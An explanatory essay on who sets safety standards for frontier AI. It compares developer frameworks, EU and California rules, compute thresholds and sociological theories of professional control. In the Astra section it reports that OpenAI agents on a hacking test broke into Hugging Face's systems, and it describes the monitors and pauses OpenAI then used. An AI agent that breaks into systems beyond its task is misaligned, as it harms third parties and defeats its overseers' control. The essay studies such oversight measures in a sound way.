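# Who sets safety standards for frontier AI: developers, standards bodies and regulators

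## What a safety standard is and who can write one

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the policy literature calls these companies developers. A safety standard for frontier AI is a shared rule or test that sets what a developer must do, or how a model must perform, to count as safe enough.

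The word "standard" is looser than this in ordinary use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental body in Geneva, defines it as "a formula that describes the best way of doing something". *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief that starts from ISO's definition, groups standards by purpose. Some settle vocabulary, some describe how an organisation should manage its risks, and others specify how to measure a product or how well it must perform. By 2024 the formal committees had mostly produced vocabulary and management standards for AI in general. Others began to address the question of how dangerous a frontier model may be, which the committees had left largely open.

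### How much help with a biological weapon is too much

A model that can explain virology to a student can also explain it to someone who wants a weapon. Two companies, the California legislature and a group of experts working for the European Commission have published documents that bear on how much help of this kind a model may give before its developer has to hold it back. The documents set different limits.

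Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the upper one when it can replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could do with the model what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Crossing either threshold does not in itself stop a release. Anthropic promises protections, including classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material) and controls against theft of the model. It also recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its model will not make such attacks significantly more likely, but it will not commit unconditionally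 to its industry-wide recommendations while competitors are free to ignore them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a similar lower threshold, which a model reaches if it can give a "novice" meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release a model above that threshold without safeguards in place. The upper threshold applies to a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could run the whole production cycle through laboratory equipment without a human. At that point OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be.

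The European experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document that shows one accepted way of meeting duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers must always assess four risks under it, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's safety chapter requires a developer that signs to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and to add a safety margin. The developer may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable, so it chooses the point at which it must stop.

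California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, by giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify that risk. The statute sets no level of assistance at which a developer must stop a release, so a developer has to stop only where its own published policy commits it to stopping.

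The differences are larger than the similar wording suggests. OpenAI reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above California's threshold of 50 people. The baselines also differ. OpenAI counts only help beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide, while Anthropic's upper threshold gives as an example baseline a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. California excludes information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is an AI model of the same general type. All three choices prevent a developer from excusing a dangerous model on the grounds that a rival's latest model is just as helpful, and this effect is probably intended.

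Older industries often state their limits as probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites American aviation, where failures that prevent safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability as a proxy for risk, which leaves out facts about the outside world, such as how many people are trying to build a weapon. Nobody has a long enough accident record to estimate reliably the probability of the whole chain of events. Whoever sets the limits must therefore use judgement, and much of the dispute is about whose judgement should count. Even Anthropic argues that third parties should eventually decide which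 developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough.

### Four separate powers

Setting a standard for frontier AI can mean writing it, making it binding, checking whether anyone complies, or punishing a breach. One organisation can hold all four powers, or they can be divided among several.

A developer that writes its own safety standard can also change it without anyone else's approval, even when the standard begins to constrain it. Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy in 2026, and in May it revised the upper chemical and biological threshold. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that an upcoming model called Astra might meet the highest cybersecurity threshold in the company's framework. By then OpenAI was also rewriting that framework, according to Free Press Journal's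 *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. It had also paused some training, so the old thresholds were having an effect.

A standard is binding when the people it applies to cannot drop it at will. A company can withdraw a promise it has published, though its reputation may suffer if it breaks one. SB 53 changes this in an unusual way, by legally requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own safety framework.

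How well compliance with a standard is checked depends on who does the checking, what they are allowed to see and who chose them. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024 and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged the risk minimal and lengthened the testing interval to six months in the next version of its policy. It deserves some credit for publishing this, but it had written the rule, found the breach, assessed its seriousness and changed the rule itself.

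A binding rule is hard to tell from a promise if there is no penalty for breaking it. Penalties range from embarrassment to fines or the removal of a product from the market. SB 53 carries civil penalties, including for large developers that make materially false statements about whether they follow their own frameworks.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

The most direct way for lawmakers to give a voluntary standard legal force is to cite it in a statute or regulation, which makes its criteria part of the law. The European Union uses a less binding version. If a company follows a European standard that the Commission has formally recognised, authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity"). Other companies may comply in their own way, but they have to show that their way meets the requirement.

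SB 53 uses a more unusual form of citation, but only for reporting safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the guidance instead. From then on, failing to meet the guidance violates state law and carries a state penalty, even if it carries no federal one.

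Contracts and procurement can give a standard force without any legislature. In December 2023, ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation should manage its AI. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all advertise certificates for it, because corporate customers want evidence that an outside auditor has examined a supplier. The certificate shows that a company has a process for identifying and managing risks, but auditors do not use it to judge what a model can do. Anda Bologa's conclusion for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, that the market is already deciding what counts as safe is therefore too broad for frontier AI. Customers also pay for protection against their own losses. A biological attack would mostly harm people outside the contract, so purchasing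 departments have little reason to press suppliers about it, although Anthropic and OpenAI rank it among the gravest dangers.

Insurers can apply similar pressure by refusing cover or charging more when a company ignores a standard. In the 1890s, Chicago insurers helped fund the electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark still appears on American appliances.

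Courts can give weight to a standard after something has gone wrong. In a negligence case, the court considers whether the defendant took reasonable care, and an industry's usual practice is evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what that involves. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though the industry did not generally supply them. Under this reasoning, a developer that matches its competitors' safety practices would have a useful defence, but a court could still find the whole industry careless.

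Standards also spread by imitation, which has probably done the most to shape them for frontier AI so far. OpenAI acknowledges in its footnotes that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework helped to shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. In the findings of SB 53, the California legislature described published safety frameworks as an existing industry best practice, and the bill then required them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by a Washington think tank, traces their resemblance to a small circle of people who worked on several at once. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported an earlier and stricter California bill and then chaired a working group on the EU code. State proposals close to what companies already did became law, and the stricter ones failed. Developers' early documents thus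 supplied many of the options from which legislators later chose.

### What each group has that the others lack

Developers can test a model months before anyone outside the company sees it, employ many of the people who know how to test one, and can change a safeguard in an afternoon. Their weakness in setting standards is that a standard that delays a release hurts their own business. At OpenAI, the people who decide on safeguards all work for the company or sit on its board. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

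Standards bodies write standards by consensus in committees. In ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, national delegations have equal votes, which gives the result a legitimacy that no single company can claim. But committees typically revise a standard only every five years, while frontier developers release new models every few months. Ziosi and colleagues add that existing standards on AI risk mainly address systems built for one task.

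Of the groups on the list, only regulators and legislatures can give a standard legal force, but they often lack the staff and access to write technical rules themselves. The European Commission appointed outside experts to draft the safety chapter of its code, according to the experts' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and California left companies to set the thresholds.

Government testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), give governments their own technical expertise. They can study a model without a commercial stake in the results. But most of their access to unreleased models depends on agreements with the developers, which limits how much they can demand.

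Outside auditors offer independence because they have no model to sell, and Bengio has argued that without them companies would "grade their own homework". But auditors need access that only the developer can give, and the developer usually pays them. Another body also has to vouch for the auditors, which is called accreditation. The UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution in January 2026 to issue certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, but no comparable system exists for people who test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. According to CSIS, drafts of both SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators dropped the requirement from both, while Illinois kept it in its own bill.

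No group has everything it needs to set standards alone, so each must borrow from the others or displace them. The sociologist Andrew Abbott built a theory of the professions around such contests for recognised control of a type of work.

### Computing power as the test of who is covered

Any binding standard needs a rule for deciding whom it binds, and "most capable" is too vague for a statute. Lawmakers have settled on counting the calculations used to train a model, which are mostly additions and multiplications. The total is a rough guide to how powerful the model will be. A slower computer reaches the same total by running for longer.

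Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model trained with about 10^23 operations has basic duties on documentation and copyright. At 10^25 operations, the developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, including those used in later training that modifies the model. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

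The measure is practical because a company can work out before training begins whether it will cross the threshold, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities require a model that already exists. In SB 53, California's legislators made this advantage a criterion for any future definition, along with simplicity and outside verifiability.

Outside verification is currently weak. CSIS relied on May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which put three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, SB 53's main duties would apply to two companies. The true number is almost certainly higher, because developers seldom publish how many operations they used and outsiders can estimate only some models. Anthropic has no model among the three, but it says it handles SB 53's requirements in a separate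 compliance framework.

A second difficulty is that a model's size may not reflect how dangerous it is. Governor Gavin Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing California's earlier bill in 2024, warning that a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model with a reported training cost of about $6 million, though the experiments behind it cost far more. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that companies may arrange their work to stay just under a threshold.

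Both problems can be addressed by letting someone adjust which models the rules cover, and the two systems differ in who holds that power. The European AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act on general-purpose models, can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, which subjects it to the heavier duties. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The 10^26 figure came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the number stayed in use because state legislators had already begun copying it into their bills.

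## Two theories of who gains control over expert work

For more than a century, sociologists have asked how some occupations come to control a type of work and the standards for judging it. Theorists of professional closure study how an occupation shuts out competitors, while Abbott studied how occupations take work from one another. Both theories draw much of their evidence from medicine.

### Closing off a market

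The idea of closure goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Open & Closed Relationships*, Weber argued that people who share an advantage will admit newcomers if they expect this to improve their own position, and exclude them if they expect more from a monopoly. Stallholders may welcome more stalls because a bigger market draws more customers, but the only two bakers in a village have reason to discourage a third. Members of a closed group still have to divide the gains. They can compete for them, ration them, or let some members keep a share permanently, which creates a smaller closed group within the first.

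In *Marxism and Class Theory* (1979), the British sociologist Frank Parkin made closure the basis of a theory of class. He classified groups by the tactics they use to gain advantages, and criticised academic sociologists for dividing classes by whether their work is manual. Exclusion is the tactic a privileged group uses to protect its position against people below it. Under capitalism, it works mainly through private property and professional credentials. The people left outside respond with usurpation, trying to take a share through strikes, for example, or campaigns for welfare laws.

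In his London Review of Books review of *Marxism and Class Theory*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to calling usurpation a form of closure, because closure restricts access to resources and usurpation attacks such restrictions. Cohen is right about the word, but groups often use both tactics. The American homeopaths who attacked the doctors' monopoly in the 1840s also founded their own societies and colleges, whose leaders decided whom to recognise as a homeopath.

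The sociologist Magali Sarfatti Larson had already studied occupations in similar terms in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977). She argued that professions came out of a "professional project", in which reformers and practitioners organised to turn scarce knowledge into secure incomes and social standing. Her *Professions today* (2018) explains why this took so much work. A patient cannot easily compare two healers, and if every healer has learned something different, there is no common service to compare. The reformers therefore had to standardise the practitioners before they could sell the service, a process Larson calls the "production of producers". They also needed someone outside the market to vouch for the practitioners, so they turned to the state.

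The American sociologist Eliot Freidson asked who decides what the work should be and whether someone has done it well. Consumers decide in a free market, managers or officials decide in a company or state agency, and the workers decide in a profession. *Theory and the Professions* (Freidson, 1989) defines a profession as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and their own work. Crafts such as masonry have historically fitted that definition too, so Freidson adds that professional work requires formal, abstract knowledge, which members of the profession teach in schools. Full-time teachers don't have to practise for a living, so they have time for research and the profession can develop its own new methods, while craft workers have to defend their trade against methods that outsiders invent.

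### How American doctors won, lost and regained a monopoly

Closure theorists describe training, a credential, an association and a legal monopoly as steps toward control of a market. American doctors took all four, though they went through a long reversal along the way.

At the time of the American Revolution, no more than about 200 men in the colonies held medical degrees. Roughly 3,500 others practised as regular physicians, nearly all of them trained by apprenticeship (Habinek and Haveman, 2019, *Professionals and populists*). Medical schools gradually replaced apprenticeship as the main route into medicine. This made closure easier, because a school can restrict admission and fix a curriculum, whereas an apprentice needs only one willing master. Degrees and examinations then let patients and officials check that a doctor had trained.

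Scattered practitioners cannot negotiate with a legislature, so they need an association to speak for them. State and county medical societies did this from early on for American doctors, who founded the American Medical Association in 1847. According to Freidson, the leaders of such associations usually argue that the work is unusually important, that lay people cannot judge it, and that members will not abuse a monopoly. A code of ethics supports the last claim. Freidson thinks professionals rarely live up to these claims, but he notes that they seldom lose their privileges quickly, partly because the evidence of failure is ambiguous and large societies depend on credentials.

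The last step is a law that punishes people who practise without the credential. By 1825, doctors had monopoly privileges in nearly two-thirds of the states, but over the next 25 years legislators opened medicine to almost anyone who claimed the skill. West Virginia passed the first effective licensing law in the early 1880s, according to the University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr*. Doctors who opposed its terms challenged it up to the Supreme Court, which upheld the law in 1889.

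Habinek and Haveman explain the reversal by separating two supports of a monopoly. Cultural authority is the public's trust in the profession's knowledge, and institutional protection is the law that keeps rivals out. Regular doctors had a weak claim to cultural authority, since many leading physicians still bled their patients and dosed them with the mercury compound calomel. Rival healers set up their own schools and societies, while populist politicians attacked all legal privileges. Using data on every state admitted by 1860, Habinek and Haveman found that both kinds of pressure could erode a monopoly. They also argue that the two reinforce each other, because a repeal makes rivals look more respectable, which makes the next repeal easier.

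Doctors thus held a legal monopoly long before they had much effective medicine to offer. Larson similarly argues that in the later period doctors had not beaten the homeopaths by demonstrating better knowledge, although they could secure a well-protected market once they had accepted the discoveries of bacteriology and had something to show for it. Nineteenth-century engineers arguably had the stronger scientific claim, and demand for their services far exceeded supply, but they never won comparable control. They worked for a few large and powerful employers, whereas doctors sold to many unorganised patients. Freidson likewise argues that lawyers who serve corporations have less power over their clients than those who serve individuals and small businesses, even though they earn more and have more prestige.

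### Abbott's system of competing professions

Closure theorists usually follow one occupation at a time, which makes it hard to explain why one group wins a type of work and another loses it. In *The System of Professions* (1988), Abbott compared nineteenth- and twentieth-century professions in England, France and America and treated them as one system. He called the link between a profession and its work "jurisdiction". Since two groups can seldom control the same task fully, a gain for one usually means a loss for another.

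Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. A doctor diagnoses by sorting a patient's chest pain into a medical category, infers what the pain probably means for this patient, and then treats it. Abbott thought inference was the part that most needed an expert. If the right treatment follows automatically from the diagnosis, almost anyone can apply it from a manual. If no one can explain how the expert gets from the diagnosis to the treatment, clients start to doubt the expert.

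*How Professional Actions Connect and Protect* (Faulconbridge, Henriksen and Seabrooke, 2021) reports a similar pattern in English law and accounting firms. Lawyers and accountants readily let new software and the technologists who ran it take over document review and the selection of audit samples. The lawyers and accountants kept interpreting the results and advising clients, which they regarded as the most valuable work. They gave up part of diagnosis but kept inference and treatment.

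A profession's claim to a jurisdiction depends on abstract knowledge. *A Disputed Hegemony*, a history of Dutch neurosurgery between 1930 and 1952, explains that abstraction allows a profession to redefine a problem as part of its own field. Doctors did this when they redefined heavy drinking as a disease, which weakened the claims of clergy who had treated it as a sin. Knowledge can also be too abstract, because people will not hand over a task to a group whose theory has no visible connection to it. Larson doubts that abstraction matters as much as Abbott thought. In her view, no kind of knowledge was ever enough by itself and the structure of the market mattered as much, which her comparison of doctors and engineers supports.

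Professions claim control over work through law, public opinion and the workplace. In the United States, Abbott argued, a profession usually builds public support first and then converts it into legal protection. Legal boundaries between occupations are sharp and last a long time. In the workplace, the boundaries blur because colleagues learn each other's skills. An experienced nurse may in practice guide a junior doctor's choice of drug, even where the law gives that choice to the doctor alone.

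A jurisdiction can also be vacant, because new conditions create tasks that no profession controls or because a profession has given up old ones. Abbott's longest example is Americans' everyday unhappiness. In the mid-nineteenth century, no profession had firm control over it. Clergy offered spiritual comfort, neurologists then diagnosed "nervousness", and psychiatrists later redefined the field again and developed psychotherapy. Eventually, clergy were borrowing the psychotherapists' methods. A group that takes over vacant work may neglect its old work, so one vacancy can lead to several moves.

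### How contests end

Full jurisdiction is scarce, so most contests end in a compromise. Abbott listed five limited settlements besides full control. In *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011) used his list to classify the results of the contest between doctors and nurses over prescribing. They reviewed 124 publications and found that seven countries had given some nurses the right to prescribe. Most of the examples in the table come from medicine.

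| Settlement | Who controls the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | One profession controls it alone | Only doctors may prescribe medicines |
| Subordination | One profession directs the work and another carries out part of it | Nurses give medicines on a doctor's orders |
| Intellectual jurisdiction | One profession controls the knowledge but lets others practise | Nurses supply medicines under a written protocol |
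| Division of labour | Two professions control separate parts that depend on each other | A doctor makes the diagnosis and a nurse then prescribes in consultation with the doctor |
| Advisory jurisdiction | One profession may interpret or partly modify what another does | A hospital chaplain helps a patient make sense of an illness that doctors treat |
| Client differentiation | Different practitioners serve different clients | Large law firms serve corporations, and small ones serve local people |

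Two of the nursing cases fit the list badly. In one, doctors, pharmacists and nurses write the protocols together, so a mixed team holds the intellectual jurisdiction rather than one profession. In the other, nurses in some countries may prescribe independently from a wide range of medicines. Kroezen and colleagues treat this as full jurisdiction for both doctors and nurses at once, which Abbott thought very rare. They also found that nurses seem to gain wider powers where the push for nurse prescribing came from a wish for efficiency.

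### Linked ecologies and the New York licensing law

The 1988 theory treated politicians and universities mostly as the audience or setting for contests between professions. In 2005 Abbott instead described the professions, politics and the universities as linked "ecologies", each made up of actors who compete for positions. Doctors and homeopaths compete for patients, for example, while politicians compete for votes and offices. An expert group can get what it wants from the state if its proposal also helps some politicians against their own rivals. Abbott called an issue or strategy that works in two ecologies at once a "hinge".

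His main American example was medical licensing in New York. In 1806 the state legislature authorised county medical societies, which could license doctors, and by the late 1820s it had made unlicensed practice a crime. In 1844 it removed the penalties for unlicensed practice, except in cases such as malpractice.

Among healers the dispute was about competition and about which treatments counted as medicine. Regular doctors faced homeopaths and Thomsonians, who followed the herbalist Samuel Thomson, and licensing was their best weapon against both. Legislators had little reason to settle a medical argument, but populist politicians were campaigning against monopolies and exclusive privileges at the time, and the medical societies' licensing power was an easy target. Rival healers could support repeal to gain access to patients, while politicians could support it as a popular vote against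 privilege.

In the story homeopaths later told about the repeal, the courts would not help the societies act against homeopaths, but the societies could still keep newcomers from practising in their counties. Around 1842 the Orange County society barred a doctor with homeopathic leanings from practising there. Fearing that other counties would do the same, he gathered his friends and got the 1844 law passed without much difficulty. The story probably exaggerates his part, since Thomsonians had campaigned against the licensing laws for years. If the law did pass easily, the hinge explains why better than the merits of homeopathy do.

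The regular doctors took decades to build a hinge that worked for them. Governor John Hoffman vetoed a licensing bill before he left office at the end of 1872, and New York's well-organised homeopaths delayed licensing until the 1890s. New York is a single case, but Habinek and Haveman used evidence from the whole country. They applied Abbott's idea of a hinge to explain why rival healers and populist politicians formed alliances.

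Abbott's other new concept was the "avatar", a copy of an actor from one ecology that someone tries to establish in another. His examples, which he treated more briefly, were computer science, criminal justice, clinical psychology and applied economics, all of which connect professional work with universities. A department of criminal justice, for instance, gives police and prison work a place in universities, with its own degrees and research. But to survive there, its staff need publications and tenure, so over time their interests can drift away from those of working police officers.

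### Objections and replies

Larson now considers her exclusive focus on England and the United States one of the faults of her 1977 book. In both countries the state was comparatively passive, and the reformers who built professions came from outside it. Continental governments were more active, and German states set strict examinations themselves. The historian Matthew Ramsey showed that a strong state could give doctors a monopoly before they had demonstrated any technical superiority. Many scholars now accept at least two models. In the Anglo-American model an occupation organises and then persuades the state, while in the Continental model the state often acts first and the occupation gains status through state examinations and offices.

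Abbott's theory is less exposed to this objection, because he studied France as well and because a contest can begin in any arena. His account of public opinion leading to law does rely on the United States, however. Researchers also need to decide how to measure jurisdiction before they can use the concept to compare countries. Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016), in *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, criticize Abbott for giving it no testable parameters. They supplied six, including nurses' education and autonomy, and applied them to health systems across Europe. Their work shows that counting staff is not enough. Sweden and Germany have similar numbers of nurses per doctor (2.9 and 3.0), but Swedish nurses have much more autonomy, while German nurses remain subordinate to doctors.

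A more damaging criticism is that both theories neglect employers. Muzio and Kirkpatrick (2011), in *Professions and organizations*, cite an influential account that named practitioners, users, states and universities as the main actors in the growth of professions but included little about the organisations that employ them. Most professionals now work in organisations, and some of these organisations have become powerful enough to shape professional rules. The largest British law firms, for example, began to train recruits to their own standards instead of through the broader programme that the Law Society favoured.

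Closure theorists have replied by looking for closure inside organisations. The sociologist Stephen Ackroyd used the term "dual closure" for an occupation's control over both entry to the labour market and particular tasks in the workplace. Managers and administrators rarely have a legal monopoly, but they can still gain power by controlling how a firm runs internally. These replies preserve the idea that occupations compete for control, but they are less useful for explaining cases where the organisation itself seeks control, because a company is not an occupation and its owners may prefer staff whom no outside association can discipline.

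Another recent dispute concerns whether professionals still gain most by shutting others out. Mirko Noordegraaf argued that professionalism was moving from protection toward "connection", in which professionals share work with clients and other experts. Faulconbridge and colleagues reject the claim that professions in general are making this shift. In the English firms, lawyers and accountants cooperated with technologists on some tasks to keep other tasks for themselves. Cooperation alone is therefore poor evidence that professionals have stopped shutting others out, and it matters more which tasks each side keeps.

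Both theories are also weak on rules that cross borders. The last step to closure is a legal monopoly, and there is no world legislature to grant one. Abbott's arenas are also mostly national, although accounting and law firms operate in dozens of countries. *Trans-local professional projects* (Blok, Lindstrøm and colleagues, 2018) credits three bodies of work with progress on the problem. One traces how professional organisations spread their practices across borders, another follows the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu in studying experts' international struggles for power, and a third extends Abbott's linked ecologies. The paper still calls the question elusive. The ecological approach has the advantage of not needing a single state at the centre, since a proposal can work as a hinge between a national ministry and an international committee.

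Larson admits that she found too much unity in the professional project because she knew how it had ended. She had assumed that a profession already existed as a single actor when its project began, but in medicine practitioners first had to create that unity. Anyone who applies the theories to a contest still under way does not know how it will end, and a group that looks like an emerging profession may never become one. It therefore helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence that a profession is forming.

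### What each theory predicts for AI safety standards

If people who work on AI safety are closing off a profession, these signs should appear:

- People who already assess frontier models issue a credential to others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes something close to this for auditors, with a basic accreditation and additional endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity. A certificate for a company does not count, because closure reserves work for qualified people.
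- A law or a customer's contract allows only holders of the credential to approve a safety assessment.
- An association can discipline its members and end their careers. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) contrasts medicine, where doctors can lose their licence, with the information professions, which had no comparable sanction.
- The group argues that legislators, customers and other engineers cannot judge the safety of a model for themselves.

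If groups are competing for jurisdiction in Abbott's sense, other signs should appear:

- Rival groups define the same danger in terms that suit their own skills. Engineers might describe it as a problem of testing models, and auditors as a problem of company controls.
- Claims move between arenas, for example when a practice that began inside developers becomes a public demand and then a legal duty.
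- The contest ends in a settlement from Abbott's list. Auditors who may only apply tests that developers have written would be subordinate, while auditors who may only comment on the results would have advisory jurisdiction.
- A proposal succeeds because it serves politicians and experts for different reasons, which would make it a hinge.
- One group sets up a copy of itself elsewhere, such as a university department or government office modelled on a developer's safety team, which would be an avatar.

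## Developers' own safety frameworks

In early 2023, companies, regulators and standards committees all lacked a settled method for deciding when a frontier model was too dangerous to release. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed one that year. A developer would name in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous, and promise the protections it would put in place before going further. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an account by someone who worked on the idea with METR, describes the hope that once a company has publicly called it unsafe to train a model with some ability until certain protections exist, its staff will have a reason to build those protections quickly.

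Anthropic published the first developer safety framework on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none.

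Developers faced no penalty for breaking the promises they made in Seoul. California has since legally required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and companies have begun to separate their legal compliance documents from their broader safety policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation, which includes practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic also keeps its compliance documents separate from its safety policy. A regulator may therefore enforce a narrower document than the one a developer's staff work from.

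### From a threat to a release

Most frameworks follow roughly the same steps, and OpenAI went through all of them in August and September 2026 with its model Astra.

A developer begins with a threat model, a plausible route from an AI model's abilities to a disaster. In cybersecurity, OpenAI considers attackers who use a model against well-protected systems, and a model that attacks systems without anyone asking it to. The second danger proved real in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

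Each developer sets the level of ability at which a threat becomes serious. OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical if it creates a danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

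According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The score was hard to interpret because Astra might have seen the test material in training, so OpenAI built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. While working on them, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

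OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High, and during development as well if the model is rated Critical. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra with tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist users who try to trick it into helping with attacks. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate classifiers and account checks to catch the rest.

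The threshold was only part of the reason for the slowdown. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and restarted its largest run only on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cybersecurity. Because OpenAI was dealing with an embarrassing accident as well as the threshold, outsiders cannot tell how long the threshold alone would have delayed Astra.

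Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI itself judged that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of organisations and would extend access to paying customers within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of testers.

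The phrase "sufficiently minimize" is the weak point of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the safeguards sections set no level of assurance and that the framework was therefore "not much of a commitment" in practice. The Astra release supports this objection, because OpenAI published Astra's refusal rate but gave no minimum acceptable rate in *Path to Astra*.

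OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to a clause quoted in AiNews. OpenAI promises a rigorous check first, which it would carry out itself.

### What the three leading developers have changed

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, from July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April. OpenAI has promised to replace its framework from April 2025. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy day to day, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board's members. Regulators, customers and rivals have no vote on any of the three companies' rules.

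| Date | Developer | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stops tracking mass manipulation as a severe risk | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Leaves all sophisticated insiders out of its main security standard | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Ends its promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever rivals do | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Begins regular public risk reports | Tighter |
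| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds security against insiders and well-funded non-state groups | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Lets the trust ask for outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Guarantees the full risk report to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular-clearance staff | Looser |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Demands stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training | Tighter |

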